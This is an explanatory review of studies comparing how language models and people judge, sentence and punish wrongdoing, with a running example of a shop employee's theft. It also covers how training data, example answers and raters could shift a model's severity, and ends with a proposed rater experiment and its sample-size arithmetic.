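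The evidence that models punish more than people do is strongest for everyday misbehaviour, where the six models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The evidence for leniency comes from newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Companies have since released stronger models, and these results may not apply to them.

### Reasoning and anger

In the kidney study, writing out their reasoning before answering made the models' judgments harsher but not their decisions. When Hosseini and colleagues switched reasoning on in the seven models that allowed both settings, ratings of the patient's responsibility for missing the transplant rose by 0.56 on the five-point scale. The share of random choices also rose, from 81.5% to 88%, mostly because of two models. In the follow-up, the models' written reasons usually described the patient as responsible and then cited fairness.

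Reasoning can also strengthen the effect of anger. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested this on open models, most of them small. They either told the model in the prompt that it was angry or changed its internal activity in a direction associated with anger. The model then read short cases of negligence or dishonesty, such as a used-car salesman who hides a defect that costs the buyer $1,000 to repair. It rated, on a five-point scale, whether the person deserved blame and whether the punishment should be severe.

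With reasoning on, changing the models' internal activity to induce anger tended to increase both blame and recommended punishment. With reasoning off, the effect was often smaller. In some models it disappeared, and in others anger made the answers milder. Telling the model that it was angry gave less consistent results in one model family, Olmo 3. The effects varied so much in size between models that a single average would be misleading.

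Tak and colleagues tested no people themselves, and instead compared the models with older psychology experiments. People in those experiments who were already angry about something else also blamed and punished more, but less so when they expected to have to justify their judgments. That expectation seems to restrain angry people, whereas the models may have used their reasoning to justify the anger. The comparison is loose because nobody held the models to account for their answers.

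Liu and colleagues found that people and models punished unfair splits more when they had to rate their emotions before deciding, and that the increase was larger for three of the four models than for people. This complicates the main result of *Outraged AI*, because both people and models had to rate their emotions in the main experiment. GPT-3.5's increase exceeded people's by more than the gap in punishment between them in that experiment, so without the emotion question it might not have been harsher than people. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in increases was only about a quarter of the gap.

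A manager who has just discovered the theft may well be angry when writing to the chatbot. None of these experiments tested an angry user, but their results give some reason to ask again the next morning in calmer words.

### One answer where people give many

A model tends to repeat the same answer to a question on which people disagree. Hosseini and colleagues put each case to each model ten times, and a typical model gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of its answers, depending on the question. Rai and colleagues likewise found that all six models' answers varied less than people's, and that too many fell in the middle of the scale.

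This comparison is unfair in one respect, since a single person asked ten times would also repeat herself. But a chatbot has many users. A thousand managers who each ask a friend about an employee's theft will get differing advice, some to dismiss her and some to give her another chance. Most may get the same advice if they all ask one chatbot, so even a slight lean could affect many employees.

Bunching can also make a model look harsh or lenient even when it gives the same answer as most people. Suppose 60% of people would dismiss the employee and 40% would warn her. A model that always gives the majority's answer would recommend dismissal every time, so its average would be much harsher than people's. If the percentages were reversed, it would look too lenient. Always giving the majority's answer could explain some of the harshness in the game about unfair splits, but not the kidney result,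 where the models bunched on an answer that fewer than a third of people gave.

Better prompts can recover some of the missing disagreement. Researchers often ask a model the same question hundreds of times and treat the answers as if they came from different people. Dillion and colleagues did this 500 times for each scenario and compared the results with the model's direct estimates of how people's answers would be distributed. In one version, the model estimated the percentage of people who would choose each rating, and in another, it estimated the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary.

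Asking a model directly for the distribution of answers generally came closer to the real spread. The best method depended on the model. GPT-5 was good at estimating percentages, but Qwen3-32B gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and did better with averages and standard deviations. On a survey of family values in 32 countries, asking for the distribution also helped more than telling a model to answer as a person of a given age, religion and education.

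GPT-5 also partly predicted which scenarios people would disagree about. Its estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real figures at 0.53. Combining models may also help. In the Reddit study, the more of the seven models blamed only the storyteller, the larger the share of commenters who did the same.

Researchers have tested these methods on questions about morality and family life, and they might work less well for punishment. They also only work if someone asks for the range of opinion. A manager who asks how a hundred people would divide between Answer A and Answer B might learn that the choice is closer than it seemed, but most managers will probably just ask what to do.

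## Do models sentence and convict as judges and jurors do?

Language models seem to sentence about as severely as judges do, and to differ less from one another than judges do. But a model that matches the average sentence can still be unfair. Suppose judges give burglars two years on average, and half of the burglars are women. A model that gave every man three years and every woman one year would match that average. Another model might treat men and women alike but give everyone ten years. Researchers therefore have to test severity, consistency and equal treatment separately.

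### The length of sentences

The most direct evidence on severity is a pilot study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), which compared models' sentences with those courts imposed in real criminal cases. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were similar in severity. The models also agreed closely with each other and across repeated runs. The data file, *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv* (Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph, 2024), dates from October 2024 and is only 4.4 kilobytes, so the models are old and the number of cases was probably small.

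*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a companion study from the University of Haifa, used invented cases so that many judges could sentence the same offender. The researchers gave two cases involving rape and violence to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude. Some of the models' prompts contained only the case, some added examples, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers interpret this closeness as greater accuracy.

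A model can be close to the judges' average sentence and still be harsher than most judges. If five judges give an offender 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, their average is 8 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 10 years differs from it by 2 years, so it counts as more accurate than the judges even though its sentences are always two years above the average. The Haifa result rules out models that are much harsher or milder than judges, but a model could still be moderately harsher or milder.

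The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence. The judges' average is a good substitute if all the judges are aiming at the same answer and their errors are random. It is less convincing if they are aiming at different answers, with some wanting to deter other offenders and others wanting to reform this one.

Consistency still benefits defendants, whose sentences otherwise depend on which judge they get. But if every court used the same harsh model, every defendant would be judged harshly.

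Models may be more lenient about releasing people than about sentencing them. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 Israeli parole cases involving sexual, drug and violent offences. The models agreed with the human decisions in 56% to 68% of cases, and their recommendations leaned towards rehabilitation for all three types of offence. That is poor agreement for a decision with few possible outcomes, because if judges had refused parole in 70% of cases, a model that always refused would have agreed with them more often.

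The difference may arise because a model can learn the usual sentence for a crime from legal texts, whereas parole depends more on what a particular prisoner will do next. This is a guess, and the two Haifa sentencing studies used different cases from the parole study.

### Rules and sympathy

Models often follow legal rules more strictly than experienced judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. A trial court had convicted a military leader of helping an army that murdered civilians. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

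In the original study, Spamann and Klöhn gave half of the judges an earlier ruling that supported the conviction and the other half one that supported reversing it. They also varied the defendant, who was either Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or Vuković, a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. These personal details had no obvious bearing on the legal question.

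Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide each of the four versions 25 times. They also compared it with law students who had taken part in a later experiment. When the earlier ruling supported the conviction, these percentages upheld it:

| | Sympathetic defendant (%) | Unsympathetic defendant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 96 |
| Law students | 91 | 92 |
| Federal judges | 40 | 100 |

The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, but it seems to have influenced them strongly. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because only about eight judges saw each version. Three judges reversed the conviction after giving reasons that pointed to upholding it, so a few reversals may have been mistakes.

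Posner and Saran found it hard to make GPT-4o less strict through prompting. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider sympathy too, it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant, and it upheld convictions more often than before. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond the rules, it gave moral and practical reasons for applying the rule anyway.

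Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-4o a better judge. The model decided much as students did, so if it is better than the professionals, the students are too, and Posner and Saran find that hard to believe. They think that judges' willingness to depart from a rule can prevent absurd or unpopular results. This is a reasonable argument, but judges can also learn bad habits from experience. Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York, where judges were legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical model that predicted this risk could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime, partly because many judges were considering other things. In that case, following the rule more strictly would have kept more people out of jail.

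The war crimes case is also a poor test of mercy. Judges usually show mercy when they choose a sentence, but this appeal was about whether the defendant had committed the crime. Horvat and Vuković also differed in nationality as well as remorse, so some of the judges may have been favouring a Croat over a Serb, in which case GPT-4o did better by treating the two alike.

Newer models' decisions are less uniform. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with six more models, each at two levels of randomness. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant at both levels, and GPT-4.1 at one. Sympathy had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro's decisions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher towards the sympathetic defendant at one level. Most of the models still decided more like students than like judges.

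The signs of sympathy that GPT-4o missed were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which it received in full. Posner and Saran are therefore probably wrong to suggest that it missed them because it could read only summaries of the longest documents.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) also found models to be strict, in a much larger set of six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Participants had to choose between applying a rule and doing justice in the particular case. The models were more rigid than people and varied less. If the shop's staff handbook says any theft means dismissal, a model might therefore recommend dismissing the 17-year-old where an experienced manager would make an exception.

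Appeals for sympathy can make models harsher. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. In one case, a mother who has fatally stabbed her partner tells the jury about his threats and says she only wanted to make him stop. Adding a defendant's statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. Across all verdicts, 15 of the 20 models became more severe on average, though by less than 0.6 points on a 15-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash became more lenient by about as much.

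Wu notes that human jurors, too, sometimes hold an emotional statement against a defendant. If the shop manager tells a chatbot that the employee cried and apologised, its advice may not be any milder.

### Whose idea of reasonable?

Courts often have to decide what is reasonable, such as how long the police may keep a driver at the roadside. No rulebook answers such questions completely, so people's own judgments matter. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco at Duke University examined whose judgments models' answers resemble. They put 25 questions about amounts to 500 people recruited through Prolific and to 26 models, with 20 attempts per model. About half of the people said what amount would be reasonable, and the rest said what amount would be ideal.

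The models' answers were usually in the same range as people's, but clustered more tightly. Some of the median answers for what is reasonable were far apart:

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes a traffic stop should take | 12 | 15 |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
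| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues see a lean towards government and corporations. None of these questions is about what a wrongdoer deserves. But a longer wait for trial or removal can mean more time locked up, so the lean would matter to people accused of something.

Some of the models' answers may repeat existing rules instead of giving the judgment requested. US immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove someone once a removal order is final, and the models' median answer was also 90 days. Nearly all the models also answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat, as several states' laws require. This wouldn't explain the answer about car safety. Repeating a rule is also little help to a user who wants to know whether it is fair.

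The models' answers were also closer to those of some groups than others. Patel and colleagues measured how similar two patterns of answers were across all 25 questions, with 1 as the highest possible score:

| Group | Similarity to models | Comparison group | Similarity to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or more | 0.706 | Less education | 0.687 |
| Aged 45 or over | 0.706 | Aged 18–44 | 0.691 |
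| White | 0.702 | Not White | 0.686 |
| Men | 0.702 | Women | 0.695 |

These differences are small. They are statistically significant, but the tests used simulated respondents, each combining different people's answers. The researchers' figures imply about 10,000 simulated respondents per group, although only about 250 real people answered the questions about what is reasonable. With that many simulated respondents, even a trivial difference would look significant.

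Among the real people, the groups differed significantly on only three of the 25 questions. One was about lawyers' hourly fees, where graduates gave higher figures, closer to the models'. Perhaps graduates have a better idea of what lawyers charge. The models may resemble educated people partly because both know more facts, in which case the resemblance is weak evidence of shared values.

The age difference is also not what we would expect if models simply adopted their raters' attitudes. Three-quarters of OpenAI's raters in 2022 were under 35, but the models' answers were closer to those of people aged 45 and over. A model might learn older people's standards from legal and business writing before any rater sees its answers. Patel and colleagues did not ask respondents about their politics, so we can't tell from their results whether the models were closer to conservatives or liberals.

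### When only the person changes

Researchers test whether a model treats people equally by giving it the same case several times and changing a detail about the person involved. Sun, Zappala and colleagues did this in *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, giving GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-o1 a mock sexual assault trial that varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay in reporting them. The human comparison group was 752 university students, according to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*, a magazine account of the study. Students may be a poor guide to real jurors' decisions, just as law students were a poor guide to the federal judges' decisions.

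In the test closest to the shop case, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025, *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*) wrote case files in Polish about a defendant who hid an item in a jacket and walked out of a shop. They varied the defendant's sex, the number of children and the value of the item. Two models, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, then passed sentence as Polish judges, with a legal range of three months to five years. The sentences differed significantly, especially for women with children, although Polish law does not list sex or children as grounds for a different sentence. Both models are now very old.

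Unequal treatment can favour a minority. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, six models recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. The difference came mainly from cases where the defendant's sexual orientation was relevant to the story.

A defendant's job can also affect the sentence, though not with every model. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked models to sentence either a doctor or a receptionist for stealing from patients. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more, a larger gap than the roughly eight months found in earlier research on people. For two versions of ChatGPT and one of Gemini, the gap was about three months at most, and the doctor's sentence wasn't always the longer one. Each model's figures are averages of only about ten answers.

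A much larger study suggests that accuracy and equal treatment can conflict. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, started with 1,100 Chinese court judgments and changed details such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial, which gave 177,100 versions. They then compared sentences from 16 models. Two results stand out:

- Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased.
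- Models whose sentences changed more often when an irrelevant detail changed tended to be less biased, in the sense that the changes did not consistently favour one group.

The first result makes sense if courts are biased, because a model that imitates them well will reproduce their biases too. The second may be partly a statistical effect, since bias is harder to detect when sentences vary randomly. Either way, the close match between models and courts in the pilot study from Haifa is not evidence that the models treat defendants equally.

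A model's verdict can depend as much on which juror it plays as on who the defendant is. Wu gave each model 12 juror profiles to play, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The juror's ideology strongly affected how severe the verdict was, and the simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds differed from their own.

No human jurors took part, and GPT-5.4 wrote the profiles, so these results show how models portray conservatives and liberals, and may exaggerate the real differences between them. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell list "identity scripts" among the possible reasons why models simulate jurors poorly. A model told that a juror is a young city-dweller who went to protests may reproduce a stereotype of such a person.

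Still, the same model can evidently be harsh or lenient about the same facts, depending on whom it is told to imitate. The shop manager doesn't tell the model to imitate anyone, so the severity of the answer depends on the model's default outlook. Raters are one possible influence on that outlook.

### What people get and what they should get

Predicting what will happen to a defendant is different from judging what ought to happen. A lawyer may need to know that courts tend to punish one group more severely, but a judge shouldn't use that fact as a reason to do the same. A model that confuses the two could recommend a sentence just because courts usually impose it.

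*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 697 pairs of people in six areas, including criminal justice, hiring and housing. The two people in each pair had identical records or qualifications but differed in race, gender, class or age. The researchers asked each model which person was likely to get the better outcome. They asked separately which person should get it, or what each should get.

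The main score is higher when a model treats a pair of defendants equally when asked what "should" happen but predicts unequal outcomes when asked what is "likely". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14 or about zero, depending on the instructions, because it often predicted equal outcomes as well. Those predictions could mislead a defendant who wants a realistic forecast, though they may sound fairer. The score also doesn't measure severity, so a model could recommend ten years for both defendants in every pair and still get a perfect score.

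When choosing between two identical people, all six models tended to pick whoever came first. With that effect averaged out, they leaned towards the person from the disadvantaged group. The order effect is a practical problem for anyone who uses a model to choose between people, such as a manager deciding which of two suspects should get a final warning.

The same distinction makes the studies of judges harder to interpret. The Haifa pilot describes the models' sentences as predictions, so a close match with the courts may show that the models can predict judges' sentences, without showing what the models would recommend if asked for their own judgment.

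GPT-4o was bad at predicting judges' decisions in the war crimes case. Posner and Saran asked it how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, and it answered 18 (72%) for three versions of the case and 17 (68%) for the fourth. Among the real judges, 40% upheld the conviction in one version and 100% did in another. Posner and Saran suggest that the model was relying on the fact that appeal courts usually uphold convictions.

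In the shop, a manager who asks what usually happens to employees who steal may hear that they lose their jobs. A manager who wants advice would do better to ask what should happen to this employee, and to ask separately what other shops do.

### Chatbots in courts and workplaces

Some judges already use chatbots, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. Posner and Saran report that judges, private arbitrators and lawyers have begun using ordinary language models for legal analysis. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein describe a loose group of scholars, lawyers and judges who have endorsed asking ChatGPT and Claude to settle questions of interpretation from actual cases. Asking what a word in a contract means is very different from asking how many years a burglar deserves. Wu reports that some lawyers also rehearse trials in front of simulated juries.

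Much of the use of generative AI in criminal justice may be unofficial. *How generative AI is changing criminal justice*, in the European Union's research database CORDIS, describes a project that is mapping this use from policing to prison and rehabilitation in Brazil, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States. The project covers tools that institutions have adopted and tools that staff use on their own initiative. The description says only that judges "might be" asking AI for guidance on sentencing, so it isn't evidence that the practice is common.

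Courts have used an older kind of software much more openly. Virginia judges received scores that estimated each offender's risk of reoffending, and recommendations for alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. The recommendations increased low-risk offenders' likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. However, racial bias in sentencing persisted.

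These scores come from software built for one purpose, and a chatbot may influence a judge differently. A score gives a judge one number, whereas a chatbot can supply a whole argument for a sentence, which may be more persuasive. Struniawski and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act classes systems meant to assist judicial decisions as high-risk, and so requires transparency and human oversight.

No reliable figures exist on how often probation officers or employers ask chatbots about discipline. Employers can do so more easily than judges, because a manager can ask a chatbot a question without telling anyone. A judge who takes bad advice normally has to give reasons that a higher court can check, but the 17-year-old may never learn that a chatbot played any part in her dismissal.

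## If a model is harsh or lenient, how can one tell whether raters are the cause?

If the shop manager's chatbot recommends dismissal and a police report nearly every time, punitive raters could be the reason, but so could several other things that go into a model. To find out whether raters are responsible, researchers would have to change only the raters and see whether the advice changes. Nobody has published such an experiment on punishment. Researchers have changed some of the other things, though, and found that a model's answers about politics and criminal justice can change a lot even when no raters are involved.

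### Other possible causes

At least five other things could make the advice harsh:

- The text that the base model learned from. It probably includes court judgments, crime news and staff handbooks. If most handbooks treat theft as grounds for dismissal, the base model may do so too.
- Example answers. The staff and contractors who write them may have their own views about theft, and some examples come from other models.
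- Written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution.
- Ratings by other models, which may be harsher or milder than people's ratings.
- The prompt. A company can add instructions that the manager never sees, and the manager may write "stole" instead of "took".

Anyone can test the manager's part of the prompt by rewording it. Testing the rest usually requires retraining a model, which outsiders can do only with open models.

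We can check the written principles of Anthropic and OpenAI because both are public, and neither document sets out how severely to treat a thief. Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude should act somewhat like a judge or mediator on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ. By default, it should give balanced information in neutral words and not volunteer opinions on heated political issues. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also rules out steering users towards an agenda and calls for a fair account of the main views on a contested question.

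These rules fit a question about the death penalty better than a question about the till. The manager wants a decision, and a model may not recognise that the choice between dismissal and a warning depends on contested values. If it does, it may describe both options without recommending either, and raters' attitudes would then have little effect on the advice. General principles could also make a model more lenient, for example if it treats an instruction to consider everyone's interests as a reason to protect the employee. A developer could test the effect of the written principles by training two copies of a model on the same ratings, one with the principles and one without.

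### Before and after training

An easier test is to ask the base model the same question. If it already favours dismissal, the raters didn't create that preference, though they may have strengthened it. Since a base model may not give usable advice, researchers can instead compare the probabilities it assigns to Answer A and Answer B as continuations of the manager's message.

Training after the base stage clearly changes how models answer. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base version of Qwen3-14B, an open model, with the version trained to follow instructions. The researchers asked each version 200 questions, ten times each, and grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the trained model's into 3.6. For 28.5% of the questions, all ten of the trained model's answers fell into a single group, compared with 1% for the base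 model.

So a thousand managers may get similar advice largely because of the training after the base stage. The researchers attribute this similarity to "alignment", but they use the word for both training on example answers and training on preferences, and imitating examples could be enough to make a model repetitive. They also grouped answers by wording, so two answers that recommend a warning in different words could count as different advice.

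*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) comes closer to isolating preferences. It compares five pairs of open models, with and without alignment, and concludes that alignment makes models less diverse in their concepts. In two of the pairs, the developers added preference training to a model that could already follow instructions, but the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people. A third pair compares Llama-Chat with a Llama base model. Llama-Chat learned from human ratings, but also from example answers that the base model had never seen. None of these three pairs can show what human raters contributed.

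Recent base models, such as Llama and Mistral, may also have learned partly from other models' output, a possibility that *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) says nobody can rule out. If some of that output came from a chatbot with punitive raters, the new base model could already favour dismissal. Someone comparing the model before and after training would then wrongly rule out raters as a cause.

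Survey questions can also mislead researchers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models tended to spread their answers evenly over the options, which made them look most similar to whichever group had the most internal disagreement. A model that chose between dismissal and a warning at random would seem to represent a town split evenly between the two, and to misrepresent one where 90% want a warning, even though the model had no preference.

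When one study adjusted for systematic biases in how models answer, the differences between models disappeared. RLHF seemed to have little effect on which population a model resembled most. This is some evidence against a strong influence from raters, but the models are now very old, and a method that can't distinguish between models would also miss a real influence.

### Changing the text

Further training on text can remove a model's political lean, even when no raters are involved. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) measured how readily models accept arguments from users with different politics. Another model played the user and argued for one side of a political statement over five turns. Left-wing and right-wing users each argued both for and against all 62 statements. For example, a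 left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is doing too much. This let the researchers separate a user's politics from the position the user defended.

The original models accepted left-wing users' arguments more often. The researchers then trained copies of two models on articles about the same 52,304 political subjects. Some copies learned from Wikipedia, and others from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok. The table gives the percentage points by which each model was more likely to accept a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's, after adjustment for other differences between the conversations:

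| Model | Original | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.2 | 13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

Grokipedia removed the lean from both models. Neither of the last two figures differs significantly from zero, so it's safer to say that the smaller model lost its preference than that it began to prefer the right.

The Wikipedia copies make the experiment convincing because they help separate the effect of Grokipedia's content from the effect of training on any encyclopedia. Grokipedia reduced the larger model's lean by 14.2 points and Wikipedia reduced it by 5.7, so only about 8.5 points come from the difference between the two. That difference may not be purely political, because people write Wikipedia and a model writes Grokipedia, so their styles may differ too.

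The experiment doesn't show where the original lean came from, because new text can remove a preference that raters put there. Elbouanani and colleagues also measured whether a model accepts an argument, not how severely it would treat an offender.

### Example answers about something else

A few dozen example answers on an unrelated subject can change how a model answers questions about crime. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained copies of GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers. One set had 200 questions on economics, such as how to design a tax, with dry academic answers that favoured free markets. A second set had the same questions, with answers based on a left-leaning school of economics. Neither set mentioned parties, politicians or crime.

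The researchers then asked the trained models about other subjects, including criminal justice, and had another copy of GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). In one set of results, the original model scored 0.65 on criminal justice. Training changed the scores as follows:

| Training examples | Right-leaning version | Left-leaning version |
|---|---|---|
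| 200 academic answers on economics | −0.32 | +0.20 |
| The same answers in a chatbot's style | −0.11 | +0.17 |
| 62 answers on business and finance | −0.12 | +0.17 |
| 100 short answers about music | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Published answers from think tanks | −0.08 | +0.10 |

The strangest result is that music preferences alone moved answers on criminal justice about as far as the academic economics did. The right-leaning version preferred country music, and the left-leaning version preferred hip-hop, pop and indie. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would give such answers, then gives the answers that person would give on other subjects. This seems plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

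The think-tank answers matter because people wrote them, whereas Claude models wrote the answers in the other four rows. The left-leaning think-tank set included some questions on criminal justice, which makes its result less surprising.

One of the other datasets, which is close to the shop manager's problem, consists of 50 answers to workplace questions in the style of a human resources consultant who looks for systemic causes and takes the affected employee's side. Training on it moved the model to the left by an average of 0.15 across ten subjects, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics data did. A company could easily choose such examples for a workplace assistant because they sound professional, and unintentionally change the assistant's advice about theft without its raters having any part in it.

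These scores measure political lean, not severity. The scoring instructions count an emphasis on individual responsibility as right-leaning and an emphasis on systemic causes as left-leaning. An answer that blames a burglary on poverty would score further left than one that blames the burglar, even if both recommend two years in prison. Three judges from other model families closely reproduced the economics results, as did a test with fixed options and no judge, but this doesn't show how severe a model's judgments are.

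The effect also varies a good deal with the model and the mix of examples. On Gemma-3, a smaller open model, the economics answers moved the average over all ten subjects by only 0.04 to the right or 0.09 to the left. Mixing GPT-4.1's economics examples with an equal number of ordinary requests roughly halved the left-leaning shift and removed most of the right-leaning one. Developers use far more varied examples than these, so a few slanted answers in a large collection may have little effect.

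Even so, the results suggest that the choice of example answers could matter at least as much as the choice of raters. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on different groups' ratings differed by only about 5 points out of 100, although their scale measured something else.

Graham and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could shift the original model's answers, by putting five of the economics examples in its instructions instead of training on them. They conclude that this is a quick way to predict which direction training will move a model. On criminal justice, it predicted the direction only for the left-leaning examples, which moved answers to the left by about the same amount in a prompt as in training. The right-leaning examples moved answers 0.11 to the left in a prompt but 0.31 to the right in training. A developer therefore can't rely on this test to predict how a set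 of examples will change a model's advice about crime.

Training can also change a model for no apparent political reason. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of an open model to support sports teams from the American South and another to support teams from coastal states. Each copy was trained on about 100 examples, each pairing a question about the model's favourite team with a team's name. Terry expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

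Both copies moved away from the original model, mostly in the same direction. For instance, both were more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. The original model rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5 on a scale from 0 to 9, while both copies often answered 0. Terry thinks the copies may simply have learned to express opinions, since the original model tended to deny having any, or that the training may have made them less coherent.

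If Terry had trained only the southern copy, its support for gun rights would have looked like the influence of southern teams. Researchers who train a model on punitive raters' labels and then find it harsher than before could likewise wrongly attribute the change to the raters. They need a second model trained the same way on labels from different raters.

### An experiment on raters

The missing experiment would compare models that differ only in who rated their answers. It could go as follows:

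1. Write a few hundred cases of wrongdoing, each with two answers that differ only in severity. For the theft from the till, both answers should have the same length and tone and state the same facts about employment law. The cases also need several levels of severity, so that people who disagree as strongly as Ruth and Dale don't keep picking the same answer.
2. Measure the punitiveness of a large number of possible raters by asking them to choose responses to other cases. General questions about whether courts are too soft would be a poor substitute, as the Tasmanian jurors showed. The researchers then invite the harshest third and the mildest third to become raters, and try to make the two groups similar in age, education and politics.
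3. Have both groups label the same pairs under the same instructions. The order of the two answers should be random, so that a habit of choosing the first one doesn't look like an attitude.
4. Train one reward model on each group's labels. Both should start from the same model and learn from the same number of labels. The researchers then use each reward model to train a separate copy of one language model, with the same settings and without any written principles or ratings from other models.
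5. Train control models on shuffled labels.
6. Ask every model about cases that no rater saw, including some of a different kind, such as a student who plagiarised. People who don't know which model wrote an answer should judge how severe it is.

The fifth step needs two kinds of shuffling. To see what training does regardless of who the raters are, the researchers can choose the winner of each pair by a coin toss and train a model on the result. If that model also becomes harsher, the raters can't be the reason. To see how far apart two models can end up by chance, the researchers can mix the harsh and mild raters, divide them at random into two new groups and train a model on each group's labels. They should keep each rater's labels together, because labels from the same rater are similar. If the models from the original groups differ by much more than the models from the mixed groups,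 chance is an unlikely explanation.

The researchers should test the reward models as well as the finished language models, because reinforcement learning can exaggerate a small difference. If one group of raters chooses the harsher answer 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores that answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In theory, reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the harsher answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

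If the original model chose each answer half the time and β is 1, the trained model would choose the harsher one 55% of the time, just like the raters. If β is 0.1, it would do so 88% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this theoretical result, but the calculation shows how raters who slightly favor harsher answers could produce a model that strongly favors them. A gap between two finished models is therefore a poor measure of how far apart their raters were.

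If the harsh group's model is harsher than the mild group's and the controls don't differ, the choice of raters caused the difference. Punitiveness may still not be the cause, because people who favour harsh punishment may also differ in ways the researchers failed to balance, such as pessimism about whether offenders can change. That distinction hardly matters to a company that only wants to know whether its hiring affects its chatbot. The company would then want to repeat the experiment with its written principles included, since these might cancel the effect.

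### How many raters it would take

Before training anything, the researchers need enough labels to tell whether the two groups really choose differently. Suppose they want to detect a difference between a harsh group that picks the harsher answer 55% of the time and a mild group that picks it 45% of the time. If every label were independent, the number needed in each group would be

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.55 − 0.45)² ≈ 390.

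The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, so if the groups were the same, the researchers would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, or a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The second bracket measures how much single choices vary by chance. The last part is the difference to be detected. Because it is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many labels.

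The labels won't be independent, though, because each rater supplies several. Someone who recommends dismissal for one theft will probably recommend it for the next, so her second label adds less information than a new person's first. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

1 + (labels per rater − 1) × correlation between one rater's labels.

With 20 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. Each group then needs about 1,860 labels instead of 390. Dividing by 20 and rounding up gives 94 raters per group.

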